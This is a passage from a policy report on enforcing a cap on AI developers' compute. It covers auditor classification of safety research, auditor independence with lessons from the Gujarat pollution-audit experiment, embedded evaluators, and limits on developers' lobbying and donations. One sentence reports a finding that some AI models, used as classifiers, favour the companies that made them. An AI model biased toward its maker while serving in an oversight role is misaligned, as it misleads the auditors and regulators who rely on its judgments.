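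Chip-hours are fairly easy to verify, but the purpose of a job is often a matter of opinion. Suppose a team at Orrin uses 100,000 H100-equivalent hours to find out why a model gives false answers. The work makes the model safer, but also more accurate and easier to sell. Counting the project as capabilities research instead of safety research would raise Orrin's research share from 45% to 50%.

Under Larsen and Dean's rule, the project would count as capabilities work because any gain in capabilities is enough. This rule is easier to audit than one based on which benefit is larger, but it could discourage useful safety work. They think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to make large gains in capabilities.

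The distinction also affects whether fixed shares are a good policy. In Gan's economic model, a government loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. An auditor who regularly finds this overlap should therefore tell the officials who set the shares as well as those who enforce them.

Since the developer classifies its own jobs first, its labels become the starting point for any dispute. An auditor can reduce this advantage by classifying a random sample of jobs without seeing the developer's labels, then comparing the two sets of labels. If the auditor uses an AI classifier, it should come from a company other than the developer, because Finke and Casper found that some models favour their makers. The regulator could publish its decisions on disputed projects, with trade secrets removed,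 so that a later developer with a similar project gets the same answer.

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when developers would be under much more pressure to misreport. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer reporting a research share of 20% might really be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. To be sure the real share stayed below 20%, a government would have to set the legal limit at 14%.

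### Whose compute counts

An accurate log of a developer's own chips is not enough if other companies' chips do some of its research. The law should therefore count compute according to who directs the work and who can use the results, regardless of who owns the chips. The table applies this principle to the common cases:

| Compute | Who should count it | Records an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
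| Chips at a subsidiary or a sister company | The developer, for any work it directs or whose results it can use | Group accounts, chip purchases |
| Rented cloud capacity | The developer renting it | The cloud provider's bills |
| Capacity rented out to others | The customer; the owner reports it separately | Rental contracts |
| A joint project with a partner | Every developer that can use the results, in full | The partnership agreement |
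| Another developer's model, used for research | The developer using it, at a standard rate per token | The seller's bills |

A test based on ownership would work badly. Amazon, for example, has a large stake in Anthropic and also runs a huge cloud business. It would be absurd to count all of Amazon's chips as Anthropic's, but a test that counted only the chips of majority-owned subsidiaries would miss any research the two companies shared. In Orrin's case, the fund owns the data centre, but Orrin's work there would count towards Orrin's cap.

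Counting a joint project in full for each partner avoids disputes over how to divide it. This overstates the industry's total compute, but that does no harm when the cap applies to individual developers. The rule should cover only projects whose results a partner can use before publication, because otherwise a developer would have to count every university experiment that its staff read about.

Lifland proposes that auditors check whether a developer's research relies on models that other companies operate. The developer's own records may not show this, so auditors need a legal right to records from its cloud providers, affiliates and partners. Larsen and Dean also recommend that each disclosure include an explicit statement about outside compute, which would make an executive answerable for it.

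Auditors can also check electricity use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates a cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 for other computer equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. If the last factor is 1.1, a site with 10,000 H100s should need about 14 megawatts at its peak. If the site regularly drew 25 megawatts, its operator would have to explain the difference. The estimate is too rough to settle small discrepancies, and it doesn't show what the chips were used for.

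### Who hires the auditor

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that all six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work before the standards exist.

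*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter professional standards, but is right about the gap. A firm that helped to design a developer's controls could end up auditing its own work. A developer could also agree a narrow scope with its auditor and then present a favourable report as if it covered everything.

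The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with those organisations, or make payment depend on the findings. These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that meets all of them may still want the developer to hire it again.

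### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories had to commission an environmental audit every year. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many paid less than the measurements would have cost.

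The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers worked with the state regulator to change four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of an honest audit. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with an average of 24,000 rupees under the old system.
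3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, not the choice of firms, made the difference. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

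Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement.

Limits on reappointment and the threat of losing a licence had not produced honest reports while factories chose and paid their auditors. This seems to be the finding most relevant to AI. The accord also lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and the experiment is a good reason to change that. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in three important ways.

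Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer. Randomly assigning auditors from a list of four would offer less protection, because each auditor could expect to be assigned to the same developer again. Engineers in Gujarat could also check an auditor's work by testing the same chimney or waste pipe. An inspector can recheck chip counts, electricity use and hours in much the same way, but no instrument can determine whether a project is safety research. The best substitute is a second reviewer, but auditors who are paid to agree with that reviewer could end up guessing the reviewer's opinion.

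The third difference is that few of the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment could have put much pressure on the people running the central fund, whereas a frontier developer could lobby ministers to cut the fund or replace its managers. So although central payment would protect the auditor from the developer, the fund would also need protection from ministers.

### Choosing, paying and dismissing auditors

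A compute regulator could approve a list of qualified auditors and assign them to developers at random. It would pay them a fee set in advance, from the levy that also funds its inspectors. Each appointment could last three years and not be immediately renewable, so the auditor would have no reason to please the developer in the final year. The old and new auditors' terms should overlap, because a new auditor would need months to learn a developer's systems.

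A developer should be able to complain about an auditor's competence or security, but only the regulator should be able to dismiss the auditor, and it should have to publish its reasons. Auditors could send their findings to the regulator and a second public body at the same time, which would make it harder for an official who favors the developer to suppress an unfavorable report.

Job offers can also put pressure on auditors, since one who hopes to join Orrin next year may be reluctant to accuse it of breaking the cap. The senior members of an audit team could agree not to work for the developer, or for a company with a large stake in it, for two years after the audit. People who had recently left a developer would have to wait before auditing it, and nobody on the team could own its shares. These restrictions would make it harder to recruit and keep auditors, because very few people understand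 frontier training systems and AI companies pay them extremely well. The restriction on later jobs should therefore apply only to the senior members who make the judgments, and the fee should be high enough to keep good auditors in the job.

### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Evaluators working inside AI companies already have some of the access that a compute auditor would need. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its policy is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

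OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one organisation has six people inside OpenAI for four months and insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Another will stay for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

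Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Because the arrangement is voluntary, OpenAI can decide how much of the promise to keep.

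The pilot covers the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems, so the evaluators' task does not include verifying how OpenAI divides its compute, although the same access could support such an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A six-week visit could not verify a cap that applies all year. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if developers ignore the findings when they make decisions.

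### Audits required by law

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement is stronger than the accord because developers can't withdraw from it, but Illinois has no compute cap for the auditors to check. An annual audit alone would also be too slow to enforce a cap, since a developer could exceed its research share for months before anyone noticed. It would work better as a yearly review of the two-week disclosures.

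A government could also employ the auditors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that national regulators collect usage reports from data centres and that an international agency monitor the national systems. A public audit body with legal powers could demand records from cloud providers and data-centre owners that an evaluator invited by the developer might never see. But it would need to recruit scarce specialists, and its head might answer to a minister who wanted the cap loosened. The Commerce Department's export-control office had lost many of its experts by the time the H20 restrictions stalled in 2025.

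### Verification built into the hardware

Hardware could eventually make auditors less dependent on the developer's own logs. One design puts a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to keep a secure record of its jobs or block work that breaks a rule. But these systems are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

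Checking where chips are is simpler, and could help an auditor confirm that a developer's list of hardware is accurate, though not what the hardware is doing. Such checks would be useful because sales records may not show where chips end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

| | Embedded evaluators | Government auditors | Hardware verification |
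|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A small expert team for each developer | Permanent specialist staff | Expensive to develop and install; probably cheap to run |
| Access | Deep, but only as far as the developer agrees | As broad as the law allows, including owners and cloud providers | Chip activity or location; little about a project's purpose |
| Main source of pressure | The developer, which can narrow or end the arrangement | Ministers, budget cuts and job offers | Chip makers and whoever controls the technical rules |
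| Position in December 2026 | In use, but not to verify compute shares | Proposed | Not ready for verifying workloads |

For a cap that starts soon, the best choice is probably a specialist team that the regulator assigns and pays. The team would have an embedded evaluator's access and the legal power to obtain outside records. Government inspectors could check its work by recounting chips and reviewing a sample of its classifications. Hardware could later do some of the counting, but people would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

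Using chips to record compute use avoids the risk that a human auditor will favor a company in the hope of a job there, but companies can still lobby the people who decide what the chips record, which software updates they accept and who can read the results. Chip makers would be closely involved in those decisions, and they have their own reasons to oppose limits on compute. A government should have independent engineers test the hardware and require the same two-body approval for any update that loosens the hardware's rules as for a change to the cap.

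## Disclosing and restricting political activity by capped developers

A government that audits a developer's chips also needs rules about political activity, because an audit cannot detect or prevent an owner's request to a minister for a waiver. The mildest rules make companies and officials disclose their contacts and donations, and the most severe would force owners to sell businesses. Most of these rules already apply to other industries, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

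### Public logs of contacts

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes paid lobbyists register and report every three months on their clients, issues and income. People have to register only if they contact covered officials at least twice for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally phones the president does not have to register. The reports name the agency or house of Congress that lobbyists contacted, but not the official or the date. The Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for people who work in corporate lobbying, notes that a company also does not report issues that only its unregistered employees work on.

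Most of those who do register follow the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks a random sample of their reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that 94% of lobbyists who filed quarterly reports could document their income and expenses, and that 93% of contribution reports listed every donation they should have. But 22% of quarterly reports included lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs, which an investigator would need to know to trace job moves. From 2016 to 2025, Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to the Justice Department, and by December 2025 the lobbyist had filed in only about 46% of them. GAO samples only filed reports, so its percentages don't cover people who lobby without registering.

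The European Union also requires officials to disclose meetings with lobbyists, which makes it easier to detect a chief executive's visit. European commissioners have published their meetings since 2014, and the duty has covered all of the Commission's managers since 2025. Commissioners and managers are supposed to meet only organisations listed in the EU Transparency Register, which includes companies, associations, think tanks and campaign groups. The register's staff can remove an organisation that breaks the rules, and it then loses access to senior officials. Without these records, researchers could not have counted the Commission's AI meetings with industry. But the European Court of Auditors noted in 2024 that officials had to publish only scheduled meetings, not telephone calls, emails or chance encounters.

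A log of contacts with officials about a compute cap should include calls and messages, and cover owners as well as developers. The fund partner who spoke to the economy minister about Orrin was not Orrin's lobbyist and would not appear in a log of Orrin's contacts. The official and the other party should each file an entry within a week. If an entry appears in only one log, somebody has probably broken the rule. If both sides hide a meeting, an investigator would have to find it through building passes, telephone records or a whistleblower's account. Even a complete log shows only that two people spoke and the subject they recorded.

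### Contact only when necessary

Governments have gone further with the tobacco industry. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, requires member states to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse gifts, partnerships and voluntary codes offered in place of law, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other. In 2010 the Philippines made this advice a rule for its whole civil service.

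The guidelines are not binding, and countries have applied them unevenly. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, compiled by civil society groups, covered 90 countries in 2023 and found none free of interference. Often a health ministry follows the guidelines while the industry talks to the ministries of finance, trade or agriculture. An AI developer could similarly avoid a strict compute regulator by going to the defence or economy ministry, so a contact rule has to cover the whole government.

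A ban on all but essential contact would probably be too strict for AI. The tobacco guidelines are based on the premise that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled, but AI companies make many useful products, and some of them want safety rules. Regulators also have to learn some things from AI companies, whereas health officials can study smoking without help from cigarette makers.

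Two parts of the tobacco approach would still be useful. It refuses to let voluntary agreements replace law, which is a reason for caution about the White House accord, and it requires necessary discussions to be held in public. Under the second rule, a Commerce Department official could still have asked Nvidia how Chinese companies might buy the H200, but the question and the draft Nvidia sent back would have gone into a public file. If a company's wording appeared in a rule with no matching document in the file, that would reveal a breach.

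### Who paid the donor

Donor disclosure covers election spending and funded research, two routes of influence that contact logs mostly miss. American super PACs must already name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. *Dependence Corruption and Democracy* calls money given this way "gray money" and reports that it has rapidly overtaken direct spending by such non-profits.

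Both sides of the AI dispute use non-profits of this kind. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic's $20 million gift could not be spent on elections, so this money came from donors the public cannot identify. On the other side, Leading the Future names all its donors, but the non-profit it funds does not.

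A committee can also legally delay disclosing its donors until after people have voted. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left, a super PAC that spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements in Democratic primaries and timed its reports so that voters would not learn who its donors were until after voting.

A law that Arizona voters approved in 2022 partly solves this problem. It requires a group that spends more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide campaign to name the original source of any contribution above $5,000, however many organisations the money has passed through. The group must warn donors first, so that those who want to stay anonymous can keep their money out of campaigns.

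A cap could come with a similar rule for funding research and advocacy. Each capped developer, and anyone with a large stake in one, would list the think tanks, universities and associations they support, including through gifts of computing time. Any organisation that submitted evidence about the cap would list its support from those companies and owners. As with contact logs, a gift that appeared in only one list would suggest that the other party had failed to report it. Officials reading the research would know who had funded it, though a developer could still fund only researchers who already agreed with it.

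### Officials with money at stake

A US criminal law bars executive-branch employees from working on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. It covers decisions about a small, identifiable group of companies, so it would apply to a cap on five developers. An official with such a conflict can withdraw from the decision (recusal) or sell the investment. Officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains.

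The law exempts small holdings and does not apply to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress. The White House can also waive it for its own staff, as it did in 2025 for David Sacks, who kept some technology investments while advising the president on AI. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, more officials and their families may own some.

Recusal works poorly for the head of an agency, because the deputy who takes over the decision still reports to that person. The head of a compute regulator and anyone who can approve a waiver should have to sell their shares in developers, chip makers and cloud companies before taking office. Diversified funds could be exempt. An investigator could find a breach by comparing financial disclosures with brokerage records and the signatures on each decision. These rules do not cover an official who owns no such shares but hopes for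 a job at a developer.

### Waiting between jobs

Under US law, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as one developer's waiver. Senior officials may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave, and the most senior may not for two years. These rules only restrict contact with the government, so a former regulator can join a developer the day after leaving and coach its lobbyists.

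Clients seem to pay lobbyists for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, though their expertise was presumably unchanged. This also suggests why a waiting period can help, since some of a former official's contacts will have left their jobs by the time it ends.

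A compute regulator could bar officials who decide on definitions, waivers and penalties from working for a developer in any role for two years after they leave, and pay them for part of that time so that the job still attracts good candidates. The ban should also cover a developer's large investors, trade associations and law firms, because otherwise an official could join the fund that owns a fifth of Orrin. People who come to the regulator from a developer should stay out of decisions about that developer for the same period. Payroll and tax records would expose most breaches, but an informal promise of a job after the ban would be almost impossible to detect.

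### Bans on donations by contractors

Several leading AI developers sell their models to the US government, which makes them federal contractors. Congress has restricted political donations by contractors since 1940. In *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026), a former White House counsel, sees contractor restrictions as the best legal route to limiting AI companies' election spending, because the courts have left Congress more room to regulate here than elsewhere.

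From the start of negotiations until the contract ends, a federal contractor may not give money to federal candidates, parties or political committees. The ban does not apply to state and local elections, or to employees who give their own money, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Federal government contractors*. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) explains that a contractor can also set up a political committee that collects voluntary donations from senior staff, and pay the committee's running costs.

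The state exemption is a serious gap because SB 27 is a state bill. A developer barred from giving to a congressional candidate can still support state candidates who oppose the bill, as far as California law allows.

Another gap is that a ban on one company may not cover donations from related companies. In 2014 the FEC accepted Chevron's argument that one part of the group had made a donation while another held the federal contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) found that gifts to national committees in 2025 from several contractors, including Google and Coinbase, may have broken the law. According to Transformer, Perplexity's $100,000 gift to Leading the Future came from a legally separate company called Perplex AI. A ban on OpenAI would not cover Tools for Humanity, another company Sam Altman co-founded.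 The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, notes that Tools for Humanity gave $5 million to the main super PAC supporting Trump a week before the 2025 inauguration.

It can also be hard to tell when the ban begins. The chip maker AMD gave the same super PAC $1 million before entering a $1 billion partnership with the Department of Energy. The Washington Examiner could not establish whether negotiations had already begun when AMD donated. If agencies published the date each negotiation began, anyone could compare it with the donation records.

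Contractors that break the ban risk little. The FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for donating $200,000. It fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 for donating $300,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. Both fines were less than a fifth of the donation, and a committee that accepts illegal money can refund it. The FEC lost its quorum on 1 May 2025, and NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* reported in spring 2026 that 195 enforcement matters were waiting. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but a prosecutor has to prove more than a regulator does.

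In October 2026, Representative Robert Garcia and Senator Chris Van Hollen announced a bill to close several of these gaps. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Senator Chris Van Hollen Announce New Bill* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- The ban would cover a contractor's executives, major shareholders and affiliated companies.
- It would last for a year after the contract ended.
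- A non-profit would have to keep a contractor's money in a separate account and spend none of it on campaigns.
- Illegal donations would go to the Treasury instead of back to the donor.

The bill would probably stop both Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei from giving to super PACs while OpenAI and Anthropic held federal contracts, even though the two men support opposite sides.

In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the full federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the existing ban, rejecting three individual contractors' argument that it violated their freedom of speech. According to the FEC's summary, the court asked whether the government had an important interest and had drawn the rule closely to fit it. The court found important interests in preventing the exchange of contracts for donations and in awarding contracts on merit. It also noted that contractors could take part in politics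 in other ways and that the ban ended with the contract.

Two of the three plaintiffs had finished their contracts by the time of the decision, so the court ruled only on whether the third could give to candidates and parties. It did not decide whether a contractor could give to a super PAC, although the FEC applies the ban to those gifts too. It also did not consider a ban on gifts by a contractor's shareholders.

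### Two years without the benefit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a rule on political donations that covers both investment advisers and their executives. Investment advisers are firms that manage money for clients such as public pension funds. The SEC worried that a politician might choose an adviser with higher fees or worse results because the adviser had donated to the politician's campaign.

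The SEC's *Political Contributions by Certain Investment Advisers* (2010) bars an adviser from charging a government client for two years after the firm, or one of certain executives and employees, donates to an official who can influence the choice of adviser. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone traded a donation for a contract. Each of those executives and employees may still give up to $350 per election to an official they can vote for, or $150 to another official. The rule also bars advisers from collecting other people's donations for such officials and requires them to keep records of political contributions.

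The rule appears to have worked. A study covered in Institutional Investor's *Study Points to Past Pay to Play in Public Pensions* found that pay-to-play became less common after 2010, and that donations fell sharply among managers with many government clients. But super PACs became legal the same year, so some of the money may have moved to them.

Even so, the SEC proposed in September 2026 to repeal the whole rule. Even a small donation automatically triggers the two-year ban (Hong, Ricciardelli and Rosen, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule*). Peirce cites four cases, all involving one-off, small donations by one or two people (*SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Proposed Rescission of Pay-to-Play Rule*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the commission "is not the nation's elections regulator" (quoted in Baker Donelson, *SEC Proposes Rescission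 of Political Contribution Rule for Investment Advisers*). Trading donations for contracts would still be fraud, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), but someone would have to prove the trade.

Steptoe's *SEC Announces Plan to Rescind Its Pay-to-Play Rule for Investment Advisers* notes that the SEC has also asked about milder changes, such as a $3,500 allowance or a shorter ban. A higher allowance would answer most of Peirce's criticism while keeping the rule's principle. The plan to rescind the rule also shows that an agency can repeal its own rule once its leaders change, which is a reason to put such a rule in a statute.

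A government could adapt the idea to a compute cap. If Orrin, its senior executives or its large owners donated more than a small amount to an official who could approve waivers, or to that official's party, Orrin could not receive a waiver for two years. Orrin would lose the waiver a donor might be trying to buy, so the rule would deter even a company that could easily pay a fine. A junior employee's donation would not count, and Orrin could avoid the exclusion by getting an accidental donation back within a month. Investigators would compare donation records with the list of waivers. The exclusion would not deter a developer that wanted the cap repealed and did not need a waiver.

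### An owner's private money

A government can attach conditions to the contracts, licences and waivers a company wants. An owner who spends private money on politics is usually not asking for any of these directly. The US Supreme Court has also protected individuals' independent campaign spending since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. A limit on Greg Brockman's independent spending would therefore be much harder to defend in court than a limit on OpenAI.

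It can also be hard to tell whether a donation came from a company or from its chief executive. LexBlog describes an FEC settlement with a contractor that had given $500,000 to a super PAC supporting Trump. The firm said the money came from an account holding its chief executive's personal funds, and the chief executive paid the penalty. Bloomberg Government warns that even help from the company's staff can turn a personal gift into a corporate one. An investigator would therefore look for a bonus soon after the donation, or for emails in which company employees arranged it.

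An owner may not need a bonus, though. If a looser cap would raise the value of someone's shares by $1 billion, that person could spend $25 million fighting the cap and expect to profit without the company reimbursing them. OpenAI has said it is staying out of the 2026 elections, and Transformer notes that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity". Even if that is accurate, the advertisements put much the same pressure on legislators.

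Owners can also gain political influence in ways that no donation rule covers, such as buying a newspaper, funding a university institute or calling an official they have known for years. Wider logs and funding lists would reveal some of this activity, and a waiver exclusion that counted owners' donations would discourage gifts to the officials in charge. Much of an owner's independent spending would remain legal, and the public would need to know about it in time to respond.

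### Separating ownership

The most drastic measure is to stop certain companies or people from owning a developer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that SpaceX now owns xAI. The US government depends on SpaceX to launch satellites and astronauts, which gives xAI's owner a source of influence unrelated to AI. A separation rule could require SpaceX to sell xAI, or a cloud company such as Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic.

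*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists structural separation as one tool for regulating the industry, mainly to protect competition. It argues that concentration also gives a few companies outsized political influence, and that waiting to regulate lets them entrench that influence. It favors rules set in advance over antitrust cases, which can take years and deal with one company at a time.

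The regulation of American electricity companies is a useful precedent. In the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled much of the industry. When Congress considered a bill to break them up in 1935, legislators received a flood of telegrams opposing it. A Senate committee discovered that utilities had paid for many of the telegrams and signed them with people's names without their knowledge. Congress passed the bill anyway, which limited most holding companies to a single connected system, banned their political donations and made their lobbyists file reports. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

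Separation can therefore work, but it took about 20 years and was not permanent. It would also have helped less in Orrin's case, because a fund forced to sell its shares in Orrin would still own a data centre that needed Orrin as a tenant, and the fund's partner would have almost as much reason to call the minister. To remove that interest, the government would also have to restrict long-term contracts between developers and their suppliers, which would make data centres much harder to finance.

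Some owners also support limits. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable even though it owned part of Anthropic, and it might have known less about the model without that connection. Separation would mean breaking up a company such as Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains models.

For a cap that starts soon, forced sales would be too slow and would start a second dispute before the one over the cap was settled. It would be more practical to block new combinations, such as a chip maker's purchase of a developer, and to limit the votes and board seats that come with existing stakes. Share registers and board minutes would reveal most breaches, although an investor can also control a company through a contract or a loan. Ownership rules would not stop separate companies from lobbying together through a trade association.

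### Free speech and the right to petition

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) protects independent election spending by corporations. Later that year, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit donations to groups that spend only independently, which made super PACs possible. Congress therefore can't ban super PACs or set a general limit on how much an AI investor gives them. Countries with different constitutional rules have more freedom to restrict political spending. Britain, for example, limits what outside groups can spend on election campaigns.

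The United States would do best to use the powers its courts have left in place. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. The court in *Wagner* upheld the contractor ban, and an exclusion from waivers would put a condition on a favour without banning speech. Courts would still examine each measure. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, because the state did not need nearly so many names to investigate fraud. A rule for five developers and their large owners would be easier to justify.

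Furst Johnson and Pardue (2026), in *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians*, argue that American politics might improve if the courts stopped accepting preventing corruption as a reason to limit donations. If the courts agreed, the contractor ban would lose much of its legal basis. The Brennan Center's *Nine Solutions for Political Corruption* (2026) instead proposes amending the Constitution to restore limits on campaign money. Three-quarters of the states would have to approve an amendment, so people designing a cap can't count on one.

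Companies also have a right to petition the government, and a developer under a bad rule should be able to object to it. None of the measures above would prevent that. The Supreme Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to register in 1954, and ruled in 1984 that the Constitution does not oblige officials to listen to anyone in particular. A regulator that limits private meetings should still accept written arguments from every developer and answer the important ones in public.

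### Expertise and abuse

A harder practical objection to disclosure is that regulators need what companies know. An engineer who expects every remark to become public may say less, and the regulator may then write a worse rule. Technical meetings that involve trade secrets could therefore stay confidential, as long as the log shows who attended and what the company asked for. An outside specialist from the regulator's list of auditors could also attend. The developer would still know more, but the regulator would be harder to mislead with someone present who understood the system.

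An administration could also abuse the rules by investigating only the donations of a company that criticised it, or by using contact logs to find out who had been talking to its opponents. Contracts already give it some of this power. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) describes an order that President Trump signed in November 2026. Contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold anything the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Congress learned about Nvidia's part in the H200 terms by questioning the company's lawyer, and an order like this could make such questioning less useful.

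The best protection is to apply the same rules to every developer above the cap's threshold, including those that support the cap, and to fix the penalties in law. Amodei's donations would then count the same as Brockman's. The official who enforces the rules should not also award government contracts, and a company should be able to challenge a penalty in court before it takes effect. American courts already offer some protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor's political speech.

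Neutral rules and court review would not stop every abuse. A judge may take months to restore a contract, and other companies may stay quiet in the meantime. The risk of abuse is smallest for disclosure and largest for measures that let officials take away business. A government with weak courts should rely mostly on disclosure and on restricting its own officials, because neither gives it much power over its critics.

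### Which measures cover which routes

In the table, "partly" means that a measure covers only some forms of a route. Contact logs and funding disclosure cover the most routes with the least legal risk. Restrictions on officials raise fewer free-speech problems than restrictions on donors. None of the six measures does much about slanted answers from a developer's own models.

| Route | Contact logs | Donor and funding disclosure | Recusal and divestment | Waiting periods | Donation bans and exclusions | Separation of ownership |
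|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Funded research and advocacy | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Investors and cloud partners | Yes, if owners count | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Job moves | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Personal contact | Yes, if calls count | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Company information | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
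| Election spending | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Models' answers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Government dependence on a supplier | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |

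## Reviewing a cap after it takes effect

Officials will occasionally have to change a compute cap, so a government needs a standing review that can tell a justified revision from a weakening of the cap. A revision is not suspect merely because a developer asked for it. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that other methods now account for much more of a model's ability. Writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter helped write that article, but its argument for updating the rules is still good.

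Reviewers therefore have to judge whether a revision serves the cap's purpose separately from whether influence produced it.

### The review procedure

1. Before the cap starts, the legislature records its purpose and the regulator takes several starting measurements.
2. The regulator logs every waiver, redefinition, budget change and missed update, with the date, the reason and the amount of compute affected.
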